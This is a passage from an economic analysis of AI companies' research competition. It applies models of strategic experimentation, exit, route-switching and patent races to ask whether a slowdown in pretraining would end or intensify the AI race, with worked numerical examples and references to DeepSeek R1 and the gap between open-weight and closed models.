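$$\frac{c}{\lambda (V + D)} \;\le\; p^* \;\le\; \frac{c}{\lambda V}$$

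Suppose there are three firms and $D$ is 25 for each loser. They stop when their belief falls to somewhere between 0.16 and 0.2, after 3.6 to 4.1 firm-years. If they could agree on a common policy, they would subtract the two losers' damage from the prize, leaving 50, and stop at a belief of 0.4, after 1.6 firm-years. Competition more than doubles the work they do on a doubtful route. Below a belief of 0.2, each firm keeps going only because its rivals do.

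Wu also finds that whether firms persist more than is best for the group depends entirely on what happens to the losers, not on the size of the winner's prize. A bigger prize encourages firms to persist, but it also makes persistence more worthwhile for the group.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, treats technology companies' investment as an implicit forecast that very capable AI is coming. But it points out that firms may instead be spending because letting a competitor get there first would be catastrophic for them. If so, a company can seriously doubt an approach and still fund it, and its spending shows more about its fear of losing than about its belief in the approach.

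One company's success can also help its rivals, for instance if they can copy it. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Cripps, Keller and Rady, 2003) analyses the case where there is no reward for being first and everyone learns from everyone else's results. Each player would then prefer to let the others experiment. In the equilibria where players change roles only a finite number of times, the group experiments no more in total than a single player would alone, although it would gain from doing more. AI companies can also learn from each other's successes to some extent, as DeepSeek showed when it quickly followed OpenAI's first reasoning model with its own. A company that expects to copy a success that quickly has less reason to fund its own expensive test of a doubtful method.

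The two forces have opposite effects, and the models don't show which is stronger in AI. Copying helps most when others can reconstruct a method from the finished product. It helps much less if the winner gains customers or a research advantage that it keeps after others copy its methods.

### Good news from a rival

Most inventions take several steps, and a competitor may complete one of them before the race ends. *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty* (Choi, 1991) describes two effects of such a success on the firms behind. Their chance of winning falls because a rival is ahead, but they also come to see the project as more feasible, which Choi sums up as "If you can do that, why not me?"

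The second effect can be large for a firm that is close to quitting. If the firm believes the route has a 0.2 chance of working, it expects to gain 10 a year, which only just covers its costs. If a rival's partial success removes all doubt that the route works, the expected gain rises to 50, before accounting for the rival's lead. That lead would have to reduce the expected gain by four fifths to make the firm quit. So a rival's partial success can keep a discouraged firm in the race when more failures would have made it quit.

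The result depends on the firm seeing the breakthrough. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) considers a two-stage race in which firms may hide that they have completed the first stage. A firm still stuck on that stage increasingly fears that its rival has secretly moved on, and this fear eventually outweighs its doubt about whether the stage can be solved at all. It then quits earlier than it would have without a competitor. Dosis and Muthoo (2019), in *Experimentation in Dynamic R&D Competition*, likewise find that firms in a two-stage race for a high-value product may stop sooner than is socially efficient. A large prize makes a firm persistent when its only choice is to work or give up, but it doesn't guarantee that competitors together do enough work.

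### Slow discouragement and sudden bad news

So far, the bad news has been the gradual accumulation of time without a success. A single public result can also make firms quit, if it is sufficiently more likely when the route doesn't work than when it does. In the example, it has to be at least six times as likely to make firms quit immediately, which is the same factor by which 3.58 firm-years of failure reduce the odds that the route works. With the prize of 1,000, it has to be about 74 times as likely.

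Suppose a large training run would disappoint with probability 10% if the route works and 70% if it doesn't. One disappointing run would lower the firms' estimate of the chance that the route works from 60% to about 18%. Three firms chasing a prize of 100 would then all quit at once, while firms chasing a prize of 1,000 would stay in the race. The number of rivals now makes no difference to when firms quit, because they all see the same public result.

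The November 2024 press reports that OpenAI's Orion model was disappointing were probably weak evidence that pretraining had stopped working. Orion was also fairly likely to disappoint if pretraining still worked but OpenAI's engineers had trouble with a large run, or if its executives had expected too much. A result that is about equally likely either way should hardly change anyone's belief, even if it is widely reported.

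Research often yields both good and bad news. *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (2022), which uses self-driving cars as its example, describes companies that improve a technology step by step and may at any time find conclusive evidence that it is or isn't feasible. A firm may not see that a competitor has found the technology infeasible and quietly quit, so it continues with a doomed project and quits late.

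AI companies resemble those firms more than the fully informed ones in the basic model, because they announce their successes in product launches and mostly keep their failures to themselves. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2025) models two players who can see each other's choices but not each other's results. If one keeps experimenting, its rival can't tell whether it has succeeded or is still hoping to, so the rival stays more optimistic than if it had seen the failures. A player may continue partly to make its rival think it has succeeded. The players always experiment at least as much as they would with public results. In equilibria where they don't randomise, they do at least the socially optimal amount and at most twice as much. Success is not winner-take-all in this model, so these bounds don't carry over to a race, but competitors in a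 race are probably also unsure what a rival's persistence means.

*Competitive Experimentation with Private Information* (Moscarini and Squintani, 2007) shows that private information can also make exits contagious. A firm that sees a rival quit learns that the rival was pessimistic, and may quit immediately too.

A competitor that stops investing may only be pausing. In the basic model, a firm that stops never resumes, but Klein, Marlats and Ménager (2026), in *Racing with a rearview mirror*, find that investment can resume when results take time to arrive. Their investors act one after another, and each has to consider that an earlier investor may already have won without knowing it yet. If the delay is long and many others have invested recently, the next investor stays out. As the earlier attempts turn out to be failures, it becomes less likely that someone has already won, and investment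 resumes even though everyone is now more pessimistic about the technology.

The search for planets around other stars is one example. When Didier Queloz began a doctorate with Michel Mayor in 1992, a decade of fruitless searching had driven many competitors away. Queloz and Mayor found a planet in 1995. AI training runs take months rather than decades, so pauses caused by discouraging results should be shorter. Still, a skipped generation of pretraining is poor evidence that a company has given up on the method, since OpenAI's flat losses ended after almost three years.

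### Outlasting the other firm

Firms may also stay in a losing business because the last one left may have the market to itself. Economists call this a war of attrition. A rival's departure directly raises the survivor's profits, whereas in the one-route model it only slows the arrival of further bad news.

*Symmetric Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games* (2015) models a market in which two firms each earn revenue $Y$ and pay costs $c$. If one leaves, the other earns $mY$, with $m$ greater than 1. The losses while both remain would be too large to bear if neither firm hoped to become the monopolist. Once revenue is so low that even a monopolist would want to leave, both quit immediately.

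A simple example shows how sharply the effect of bad news can change. Suppose costs are 10 a year, the interest rate is 10%, a lone firm earns twice the revenue, and both firms expect revenue to stay at its current level.

- At a revenue of 8, each firm loses 2 a year. Being alone would bring a profit of 6 a year, worth 60 in total. A firm is willing to wait if its rival has about a 3.3% chance of leaving each year, since 3.3% of 60 is 2. If both behave that way, the first exit takes 15 years on average.
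- At a revenue of 6, each loses 4 a year and a monopoly is worth only 20. The chance of leaving rises to 20% a year for each firm, and the first exit comes after two and a half years on average.
- At a revenue below 5, a monopoly would lose money too, and both leave at once.

The first piece of bad news ends the struggle sooner and leaves one firm in a stronger position than either had before, while a little more bad news ends the industry. Measured by the number of competitors, the race eases in both cases, but in the first the survivor could well start spending more.

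Firms don't know how soon their rivals will give up, partly because they don't know what else those rivals could do. In Kwon and Palczewski's *Exit game with private information* (2022), each firm has a payoff from leaving that its competitor cannot observe, and the firm that remains becomes a monopolist and stays forever. Cao and Palczewski's *Nonzero-Sum Stochastic Exit Games with Singular Belief Dynamics* (2026) lets the monopolist leave later, as happened with VHS video and with coal mining in many countries. Both firms may then leave the market within a finite time, and firms with different exit payoffs may leave at the same moment, neither of which happens when a monopoly is always worth keeping.

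A firm's payoff from quitting includes whatever it can get for its staff and equipment. For an AI company this could be substantial, since other companies would rent its chips and hire its researchers. But those assets are worth most while the rest of the industry is still expanding. News that discourages every developer at once also lowers the assets' resale value, which makes quitting less attractive just when more firms want to quit.

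News that a technology is dangerous can also produce a war of attrition. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that earn more as their technology advances, but each advance by the leader risks a disaster that wipes out both. A firm that stops developing keeps earning from what it has already built. If another month of development would raise profits by 2% but carried a 3% risk of disaster, a firm would prefer to stop as long as its rival stopped too.

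If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop at or before a definite point. If they find out only after a delay, each wants to wait until it has confirmed that its rival has stopped. When the delay is long enough, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. Both firms may therefore keep racing even after bad news that they both believe and that gives both a reason to stop.

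### What a firm can do instead

Whether pessimistic firms quit depends on what they get by quitting. In the one-route model, that is a payoff outside the race, which was zero in the examples. If a firm could instead earn $s$ a year by using its money and staff elsewhere, it would stop when $p\lambda V = c + s$. With $s$ at 5 and the prize $V$ at 100, the belief $p$ at which firms stop rises from 0.2 to 0.3, and they give up after 2.5 firm-years.

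Competitors with different fallbacks will therefore leave at different times, even if they agree about the evidence. Das, Klein and Schmid (2024) study two players who differ only in what they can earn safely elsewhere. In the equilibrium where each player follows a simple cutoff rule, the player who can earn more elsewhere experiments less. They suggest this is one reason innovations often come from startups instead of market leaders.

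On that logic, a large technology company with other profitable products should abandon a doubtful route before a startup that has only AI to sell. But the large company can have more reason to stay if a rival's success would destroy the business it would fall back on. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* says that the few companies able to invest on this scale have few comparably attractive investments. The review gives this as a reason not to read all their spending as confidence, but the lack of alternatives also suggests that their fallback outside AI is weak and that they would need very bad news to leave.

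In Das and Klein's model, firms that lose faith in a new method switch to an established method of reaching the same breakthrough, so they stay in the race. In Besanko and Wu's model, firms can switch to a separate project with a known payoff. Das and Klein attribute the large gap between the two papers' results to this difference.

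## What changes when another route leads to the same prize?

When competitors have another route to the same prize, news that would empty a one-route race may only change what they work on.

### A proven method and an uncertain one

Das and Klein motivate their model with Alzheimer's disease. Donepezil, the standard drug, raises the level of a neurotransmitter (a chemical messenger in the brain) and slows the disease without curing it. Researchers then spent about a decade on drugs that counteract the protein plaques in patients' brains. When those attempts failed, some kept the goal of reducing the plaques but began to explore whether raising neurotransmitter levels could achieve it.

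In the model, two firms race for one breakthrough, and each uses one of two methods at any moment. The established method succeeds at a known rate $\lambda_0$. The innovative method either works for both firms or for neither. If it works, firm $i$ succeeds with it at a higher rate $\lambda_i$. Each firm sees what the other tries and whether it succeeds, so both always hold the same belief $p$ that the innovative method works. The first breakthrough ends the race. The winner gets a share $\alpha$ of the prize and the loser gets the rest. Das and Klein interpret $\alpha$ as the strength of patent protection, from 1/2 (none) to 1 (the winner takes all). Neither method costs anything, but both firms prefer an early payoff to a late one.

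As failures accumulate, the belief falls. Identical firms switch to the established method when the two methods offer the same chance of immediate success:

$$p^*\lambda_1 = \lambda_0$$

In the one-route model, the stopping belief depended on the prize and the cost, but here it depends only on how good the other method is. A prize ten times as large doesn't make firms persist longer with the innovative method, because it raises the value of both methods by the same factor. If the innovative method would succeed at a rate of 0.5 a year and the established one succeeds at 0.16, both firms switch at a belief of 0.32. They then wait about three more years on average for a breakthrough. Somebody almost surely succeeds eventually, because the established method works.

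Identical firms switch routes at the time that maximises their joint profit and minimises the expected wait for a breakthrough, however strong patents are. Rivalry therefore doesn't make them stay too long on the first route, unlike in Besanko and Wu's model, where the fallback is a separate project.

Firms of unequal ability do not switch so neatly. If the weaker firm's success rate on a working method is 0.4, the stronger firm's is 0.5 and both discount the future at 10% a year, Das and Klein's formulas give these switching beliefs:

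| Arrangement | Stronger firm switches at | Weaker firm switches at |
|---|---|---|
| The firms form a cartel, or there is no patent protection | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| The winner gets 62% of the prize (fastest breakthrough) | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| The winner takes all | 0.32 | 0.37 |

Each failure by the weaker firm also discourages the stronger one, which then has less time to use its advantage. A cartel therefore moves the weaker firm off the innovative method early. A weaker firm competing for the whole prize wants to discourage its rival, so it keeps trying. With any patent protection, it stays longer than a cartel would like, but it stays long enough to delay the breakthrough only if patents are strong, and it leaves too early if they are weak. In the example, the weaker firm stays only about seven weeks too long when the winner takes all, so rivalry affects the timing of the switch much less than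 the existence of a second method affects the outcome.

Das and Klein's model cannot show whether racing becomes more or less intense. It fixes the amount of research each firm does and makes both methods free, so firms have no reason to leave and no way to speed up. They cite Pfizer's withdrawal from Alzheimer's research in January 2018, while its competitors continued, as a sign that firms differ, but no firm in their model can withdraw.

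### Two routes that can both fail

Adding a second route to the earlier numerical example makes exit possible again. As before, firms initially assign a probability of 0.6 to route A working. If it works, it succeeds at a rate of 0.5 per firm-year. The prize is 100 billion dollars, and a firm-year of work costs 10 billion. Route B has the same prize and cost. It works with probability 0.4, independently of A, and if it works, it succeeds at a rate of 0.4 per firm-year.

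Firms that decide jointly will put each month's work where success is most likely. At the start, A's expected success rate is 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.30, against 0.16 for B, so everyone works on A. If no one succeeds, their belief in A falls to 0.32 after 2.32 firm-years, and the two routes are then equally attractive. From then on the firms split their work, with about 58% on B and 42% on A, because failures on B alone would make A the better bet again. They quit when their belief has fallen to 0.2 for A and 0.25 for B, because neither route then covers its cost.

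By then they have worked for 5.32 firm-years, compared with 3.58 when A was the only route. If nobody succeeds, they spend 53 billion dollars instead of 36 billion. The chance that somebody wins the prize rises from 50% to 60%.

Redirection is complete in Das and Klein's model but partial here because their fallback is a proven method and the one here is untested. Firms already know a proven method's success rate, so failures don't lower their estimate of it, and once they prefer it they have no reason to go back. With an untested route, each failure makes firms less confident that it will work, as happened with the original route.

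A second route matters most when the bad news is sudden. In the one-route race, a single disappointing training run lowered the firms' belief in A from 60% to about 18%, and they all quit at once. With B available, every firm switches to B after the same result, and each expects to gain 16 billion dollars a year at a cost of 10 billion. If B fails too, they give up after another 1.73 firm-years.

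A larger prize also makes the fallback more important. If the prize is 1,000 billion dollars, firms with only route A quit after 8.59 firm-years, while firms with both routes continue for 16.7, almost twice as long. When the prize was 100 billion, the second route increased their effort by only about half. Das and Klein's switching belief did not depend on the prize. So a large prize keeps competitors in the race much longer, but does little to keep them on a failing route when a better one is available.

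### Bad news about one route, good news about another

The second route offsets only part of the loss from the slowdown. The table below shows the race's total value to all firms, which is the expected prize minus the expected costs, without discounting.

| Situation | Belief in A | Belief in B | Expected yearly gain on the better route, before costs (billion dollars) | Value of the race (billion dollars) |
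|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.40 | 30 | 28 |
| After 2.32 firm-years of failure on A | 0.32 | 0.40 | 16 | 7.5 |
| The same, with no route B | 0.32 | none | 16 | 3.4 |
| A ruled out, partial success on B | 0 | 0.90 | 36 | 57 |

After the failures on A, the firms are still racing, but the project is worth about a quarter of what it was. Many would probably slow down if they could choose how hard to work.

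If a partial success on B raises the belief in B to 0.9, B's expected success rate becomes 0.36, which is higher than A's was before anything went wrong. The race is then worth twice as much as at the start, even if A has failed for good. A belief in B of about 0.68 would restore the race's original value.

Bad news about the old route cannot cause such an increase by itself. It may lead firms to test B sooner, but those tests may also go badly. Since firms start with a belief of 0.4 in B, the chance that testing ever raises it to 0.9 is at most 0.4/0.9, or 44%. Anyone who expects a slowdown to intensify a race therefore needs separate evidence that the alternative route is doing well. In AI, o1 provided some of that evidence before the bad news came.

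### What rivalry might change

These calculations treat the firms as a single decision-maker. Identical rivals who see each other's failures might act much as that decision-maker would. They do in Das and Klein's model, but that model has only one uncertain method and no costs.

Rivalry matters more if losing does damage. Suppose again that three firms race and that defeat costs each of the two losers 25 billion dollars. Firms deciding together would subtract that damage from the prize, so they would expect a year's work on route B to bring 8 billion dollars, less than its cost of 10 billion, and would not start. A firm deciding for itself ignores its rivals' losses, expects the same work to bring 16 billion, and starts, so competition leads firms to switch to route B when they would otherwise have quit the race.

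Competition may also raise total effort, which Das and Klein hold fixed. *Distributional Competition* (Whitmeyer, 2026) models firms that can choose and pay for any chance of success by each date. In this model, rivals work harder and make breakthroughs sooner than would be best for them jointly. But the firms do not learn from failure, so the result does not show how effort responds to bad news.

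Secrecy slows progress. Akcigit and Liu (2013) show in *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* that a firm that finds a dead end may switch routes without telling its rivals, who then waste time on the old one.

### Do the routes fail together?

So far, failure on A has not changed firms' beliefs about B. Real routes are often related, and the relation can matter as much as the beliefs. At one extreme, exactly one of the two routes works. In another case, both depend on a common foundation, which is sound with probability 2/3. If it is sound, A works with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.6, independently of each other. In every case, firms start with a belief of 0.6 that A works and 0.4 that B works.

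| Relation between the routes | Belief in B after 2.32 firm-years of failure on A alone | Total effort before firms quit | Chance that somebody wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.40 | 5.32 firm-years | 60% |
| Exactly one works | 0.68 | They never quit | 100% |
| Common foundation | 0.26 | 3.58 firm-years | 50% |

If exactly one route works, failure on A raises the firms' belief in B. They start dividing their work between the routes after only 1.26 firm-years, in proportions that keep the two beliefs at 0.44 and 0.56. From then on, each expects to gain 22 billion dollars a year, well above the cost, so they continue until one of them wins. If the routes share a common foundation, failure on A lowers the belief in B too. By the time the firms are ready to give up on A, their belief in B has fallen to 0.2, which is too low to justify the cost. They therefore quit without trying B,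 at the same point as they would have if B had not existed.

*Negatively Correlated Bandits* (Klein and Rady, 2010) analyses the case where exactly one route works. In one of its examples, one drug company is convinced that a virus causes a disease, and another that a bacterium does. Each company can pursue only its own hypothesis or take a safe payoff. When one company fails, the other becomes more optimistic, and when both work at the same pace without success, neither learns anything. The two can never both be very pessimistic, so if a working route is valuable enough relative to the safe payoff, at least one company is always experimenting, and they eventually learn which hypothesis is right.

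That conclusion depends on knowing that one of the two sides is right, but the disease could instead have a genetic cause. When Klein and Rady add the possibility that both hypotheses are wrong, each failure on one route still makes the other look better by comparison, but it also makes it more likely that both will fail. The players may then stop before they learn the answer.

Companies in a technology race can usually change routes. *Strategic Learning in Teams* (Klein, 2010) models two players who can each work on either of two routes or take a safe option. When the stakes are high, each player can work on whichever route currently looks better, and this is also the best policy for the two together. The stakes count as high when a working route pays at least $4(r+\lambda)/(2r+3\lambda)$ times as much as the safe option, where $r$ is the discount rate and $\lambda$ is the success rate of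 a working route. With a discount rate of 10% and a success rate of 0.5 a year, that is about 1.4 times. The model assumes that switching is free and that one player's success takes nothing from the other, so the result describes how competitors respond to information but not how they fight over the prize.

Chatterjee and Evans (2004), in *Rivals' Search for Buried Treasure*, bring that competition back into the model. In each period, two firms choose between two projects, one of which is right, and each sees the other's past choices. They search efficiently if the projects differ only in their chance of being right. If the projects also differ in other ways, such as cost, the firms may duplicate each other's work too much or too little. Pretraining and reasoning training have had very different costs, so we have no general reason to expect AI companies to divide their efforts well.

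What competitors learn from one another also depends on whether they can see each other's results. *On Games of Strategic Experimentation* (Rosenberg, Salomon and Vieille, 2010) compares races where everyone sees results with races where everyone sees only who is still trying. When results are public, a rival's success is good news for a firm on a similar route and bad news for one whose route works only if the rival's doesn't. When results are private, a rival's exit discourages firms on similar routes and encourages firms on opposed ones. A company's public retreat from pretraining could therefore discourage others that pretrain in the same way and encourage one that has bet on a different method.

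### How pretraining and reasoning training are related

People can come close to assuming, without noticing, that exactly one route works. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, observe that basic research sometimes has only one right approach, and nobody knows in advance which it is. An executive who is certain that very capable AI will arrive, and unsure only of the method, has to become more confident in the remaining methods whenever one fails, while an executive who doubts that the goal is reachable at all may treat the same failure as a reason to leave. Two companies can therefore agree about the results of every experiment and still respond in opposite ways.

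Pretraining and reasoning training do not compete in this way, because reasoning training builds on pretraining. As with the common foundation, bad news about pretraining can also be bad news for reasoning training, but that depends on what the news is. If a larger pretraining run would bring little improvement, existing models are no worse as starting points for reasoning training, as o1 and o3 showed.

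Reasoning training's dependence on pretraining could still become important later. If reasoning training exhausts the abilities it can draw from the current generation of models, further progress may need better pretraining, and a stall in pretraining would then stall both routes. The two routes also share inputs and customers. An electricity shortage would make both more expensive, and if buyers stopped paying for more capable models, success by either route would be worth less.

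### Crowding into the same alternative

Competitors that leave a disappointing route may all choose the same replacement. This does no harm in the numerical example, because two firms on one route succeed at twice the rate of one. If the firms repeat each other's experiments, the second firm raises the success rate by less.

Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, show why researchers crowd onto the same problem even when spreading out would produce more. Suppose two researchers can each choose between two problems, one more valuable than the other. A researcher working alone on a problem has a 50% chance of solving it, and two working on the same problem have a 75% chance. Putting both on the more valuable problem maximizes their combined expected output only if it is worth at least twice as much as the other. But each researcher will join the other there once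 it is worth a third more, because part of the newcomer's expected gain comes from reducing the other's chance of winning.

Hopenhayn and Squintani's problems have separate prizes, whereas rival routes to very capable AI share one, so their result does not carry over directly. Matros and Smirnov (2016), in *Duplicative search*, study a single prize hidden somewhere on an island. If two rivals cannot avoid searching the same places, they use up the prize's whole expected value looking for it. If they can coordinate even a little and the area is small enough, each can expect a profit. Published research and staff who change employers may give AI companies some of that coordination.

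Competition among many firms can also favour the quickest projects over the most valuable ones. Bryan, Lemus and Marshall (2022), in *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation*, use the example of a vaccine worth 10 and an easier drug treatment worth 6, where the arrival of either one halves the value of the other. The total value is 13 if the vaccine is invented first and 11 if the drug is. The firm that makes the first invention collects its full value, but each of $N$ firms can expect only $1/N$ of the value of the second. As the number of firms grows, each one cares more about being first with something, so the drug becomes more attractive.

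Bryan and colleagues estimated the size of this distortion from the projects that drug companies chose in the first six months of the Covid-19 pandemic, before large government subsidies. If projects had been allocated in the way that was best for society, 74% more firms would have worked on vaccines. Most of this gap arose because firms could not capture the full social value of a vaccine. Racing caused 10.2% of the gap, which would have remained even if firms could capture that value. The estimate depends on the paper's model of how firms choose projects.

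By the same logic, when many companies are racing to build AI, they should shift towards methods that show results soon, such as reasoning training on programming tasks that a computer can check, even if a slower line of research would be worth more. This prediction holds only if the quick method also offers more immediate value per year of work. *The direction of innovation*, an earlier paper by Bryan and Lemus (2017), also identifies an opposite pull, because firms choose difficult inventions when they can keep more of the value. A method that rivals cannot easily copy may therefore attract investment even if it is slow.

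Economists disagree about whether competition narrows research. According to Das and Klein, Dasgupta and Maskin find that competing firms choose projects that are too similar when unusual projects cost more. *The road not taken* (Letina, 2016) finds that more intense competition increases the variety of projects and reduces duplication. In Letina's model, each firm picks from a range of approaches, knowing that exactly one will succeed, and more firms try the cheap approaches than the expensive ones. Which result fits AI better depends on whether companies have many plausible alternatives to pretraining or only one that they all regard as the obvious next step.

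### When to expect exit and when redirection

A single rule covers both responses. Let each route $i$ have its own belief $p_i$, success rate $\lambda_i$ and yearly cost $c_i$, and let $s$ be what a firm could earn in a year by leaving the race. The firm stays as long as

$$\max_i\,(p_i\lambda_i V - c_i) > s$$

If the inequality still holds but a different route now gives the highest value, the firm switches to that route. If it fails for every route, the firm exits. The rule leaves out the chance of partial success, which can make a route worth exploring at a loss for a while. Real firms may therefore persist longer than the rule implies.

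Exit is the likelier response to a slowdown under any of these conditions:

- The news lowers the value of the goal itself, or raises a cost that all routes share. In the example, route B is worth starting only if the prize is above 62.5 billion dollars. If the prize falls from 100 to 60, firms quit after 2.2 firm-years on A and never try B.
- Confidence in the alternative falls along with confidence in the original route. Investors would then cut funding for reasoning training on hearing that pretraining had stalled, even though reasoning results were unchanged.
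- Firms cannot take much with them. Once A has failed for good, B is worth only 4.6 billion dollars to all firms together, so higher combined switching costs would make them leave. Data centres that can serve several methods reduce those costs.

Firms are more likely to redirect their spending when the bad news concerns only one route and another is already expected to return more than it costs. Spending on the failing route should then fall while spending on the other rises. Total spending may change, depending on how promising the new route is. Firms that are relatively weak at the old method should move first, as in Das and Klein's model, and the strongest should move last.

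These predictions would be wrong if companies cut their total research while an affordable alternative was still producing good results, because the second route would then not be sustaining the race as the models predict. If companies kept spending after every available route looked unprofitable, something the rule leaves out would have to explain it, such as fear of the harm a rival's victory would do them.

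## Could a slowdown make competition fiercer?

A second route can keep competitors in a race, but by itself it doesn't make them try harder than they did before the bad news. The slowdown would do that only if it made extra effort more rewarding or falling behind more harmful. It might do so by bringing competitors closer together, giving followers a fresh start on a new method, pushing them towards bolder research, or moving the contest from better models to better products.

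### A stalled leader gets caught

If the leader's next advance takes longer while followers can still copy the last one, the gap between them shrinks. Several economists have concluded that competitors try hardest when a race is close. In *Racing with Uncertainty*, Harris and Vickers (1987) modelled a race in which progress depends partly on luck. In their model, the leader works harder than the follower, and effort rises as the gap closes. In *Dynamic R&D Competition*, Grossman and Shapiro (1987) found that both firms in a two-stage patent race step up their research if the follower catches up.

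Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, add price competition. Level firms sell equally good products and undercut each other, so each has a lot to gain from pulling ahead. A firm that is behind has less to gain, because catching up only brings it level, where profits are thin. To test this, they counted the patents of 311 companies listed in London between 1973 and 1994, giving more weight to those cited by later patents. Industries whose firms were technologically close innovated more at every level of competition. This doesn't prove that closeness caused the innovation, and these industries weren't reacting to bad news about a technology.

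Laboratory experiments give mixed support to the idea that rivals compete harder when they are close. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, paired people in races towards a fixed target and let them choose no, low or high effort in each round. In theory, level players should both choose high effort, but once one is two or more points ahead, the leader should choose low effort and the other should give up. Average effort followed this order, highest when players were level and lowest when they were behind. Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2018), in *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, cut the profits of level players and found that they invested more, while those who were behind invested less. But when Zizzo (2002) tested Harris and Vickers's model in a paper also called *Racing with uncertainty*, leaders did not invest more than followers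 who were close behind, and effort mostly didn't vary with the gap as predicted.

A slowdown would also change more than the gap. In the model of Aghion and colleagues, two firms are either level or one step apart. Let $\pi$ be the leader's profit and $\Delta$ the share of it that a level firm gains by moving ahead. Followers copy the leader at a rate of $h$ even if they do no research. If future profits count as much as present ones, a level firm advances at the rate $n_0$ and a follower's research adds $n_{-1}$ to its copying rate:

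$$n_0 = \sqrt{h^2 + 2\Delta\pi} - h \qquad\qquad n_{-1} = \sqrt{h^2 + n_0^2 + 2\pi} - h - n_0$$

Research at a rate of $n$ costs $n^2/2$. The table works through an example.

| Situation | Effort of a level firm | Effort of a follower | Share of time level | Average spending of both firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point ($\pi=0.5$, $\Delta=0.8$, $h=0.2$) | 0.72 | 0.33 | 27% | 0.18 |
| A lead brings a fifth of the profit ($\pi=0.1$) | 0.25 | 0.10 | 38% | 0.03 |
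| Copying is faster ($h=0.5$) | 0.52 | 0.21 | 40% | 0.12 |
| Level firms earn nothing ($\Delta=1$) | 0.82 | 0.29 | 23% | 0.19 |

If a lead becomes less profitable or easier to copy, the firms are tied more often but spend less on research. Tougher price competition raises spending, but only slightly, because firms that try harder to escape a tie are tied less often. The leader does no research in the model, because the model assumes that a follower can always copy the leader's previous technology. Even so, it shows that a slowdown can both narrow the gap between firms and make the race less intense.

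Ioannou, Makris and Ornaghi (2021) show that when rivals' products become easier to substitute for each other, level firms may invest more or less, depending on how productive research is. A scaling slowdown lowers that productivity, so it may change whether tougher competition raises or lowers these firms' investment.

Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, questions whether close races are the most intense. In his model, a firm's chance of success depends on its current research and on the knowledge it has already built up. For a given total of knowledge, the two firms together spend most when one knows more than the other. The leader can ease off because its past work keeps giving it a chance to win, while the follower has to make up the difference and so usually spends more. When Transmeta unveiled a power-saving chip in 2000, for example, Intel promised to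 match it within about a year.

The exception is when knowledge brings increasing returns. The follower then spends less than the leader early in the race, and total spending is highest when the firms are level. This might apply to AI if better models speed up research on their successors, because each advance would then make the next one easier. If better models don't speed up that research, a slowdown that lets followers catch up could reduce total spending, because they would no longer be spending heavily to close the gap.

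This mechanism has a clear effect on only one of the five measures of racing, how close the leaders are to each other. Its effect on total spending depends on why the gap closed and whether past research continues to yield benefits.

### A new method reopens the race

In some models, being slightly behind is enough to make a firm quit. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues consider two firms that would both lose money if neither ever gave up. The more experienced firm will be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable. The other firm knows it will have to quit then, so it quits now, even if it is only a day behind and might still win by luck.

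This changes if the follower has a chance to become the favourite. Suppose that a prize of 100 billion dollars takes two steps to reach, and that each firm spends 10 billion a year. A firm completes the first step at a rate of 0.25 a year and the second at a rate of 0.5, and discounts the future at 10% a year. While both firms are on the first step, completing it before the rival does is worth about 67 billion dollars. A year's work brings an expected 17 billion, more than it costs, so both compete. Once one firm reaches the second step, completing the first is worth only 36 billion to the follower, because it would still face a rival on the second. A year's work then brings the follower an expected 9 billion, less than it costs, so it quits.

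If a slowdown blocks the second step and everyone has to start again with a different method, the follower has a reason to compete again. Dario Amodei of Anthropic described something similar in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, his January 2025 response to DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, which had just cut the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia by about 17%.

Amodei argued that companies were then spending little on reasoning training, and that raising the amount from $100,000 to $1 million was enough for huge gains. Pretraining a mid-sized model such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by comparison, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Any company with a strong pretrained model could therefore build a good reasoning model cheaply. DeepSeek had released a strong pretrained model, V3, in December 2024. It then added reasoning training to make R1, which in Amodei's judgement essentially replicated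 OpenAI's o1. He called this a "crossover point", at which several companies could temporarily do well, and predicted that this would "rapidly cease to be true" as they all spent more on the new method.

R1 doesn't show that a newcomer with little money could catch up. Amodei cites reports that DeepSeek had about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, worth around a billion dollars, and guesses that the major American developers had only two or three times as many. He had a stake in the argument because he ran a competitor and wanted stricter limits on chip exports to China. In an interview with ChinaTalk, he said the real news was that there was one more competitor, and that several companies, probably including DeepSeek, would spend much more.

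R1 was an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its parameters. The gap between such models and the best closed ones has grown slightly since then, at most. Epoch AI found that open models trailed by an average of three months, or 7 points on its capabilities index, between January 2023 and October 2025. From January to May 2026, they trailed by four months, or 8 points, with a margin of error from 7 to 11 points. Epoch AI warns that this may understate the gap, because open models do worse on private tests and leading companies don't release all their best models.

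Other comparisons give different estimates of the gap. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, found that the best open model in June 2026 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier on another general index, although the newest closed model was well ahead of both. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a cybersecurity lag of six to seven months in October 2026. According to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute had put the cybersecurity gap at four to seven months in August and thought it was closing. Lambert (2026) points out in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that a single number doesn't show differences between kinds of ability.

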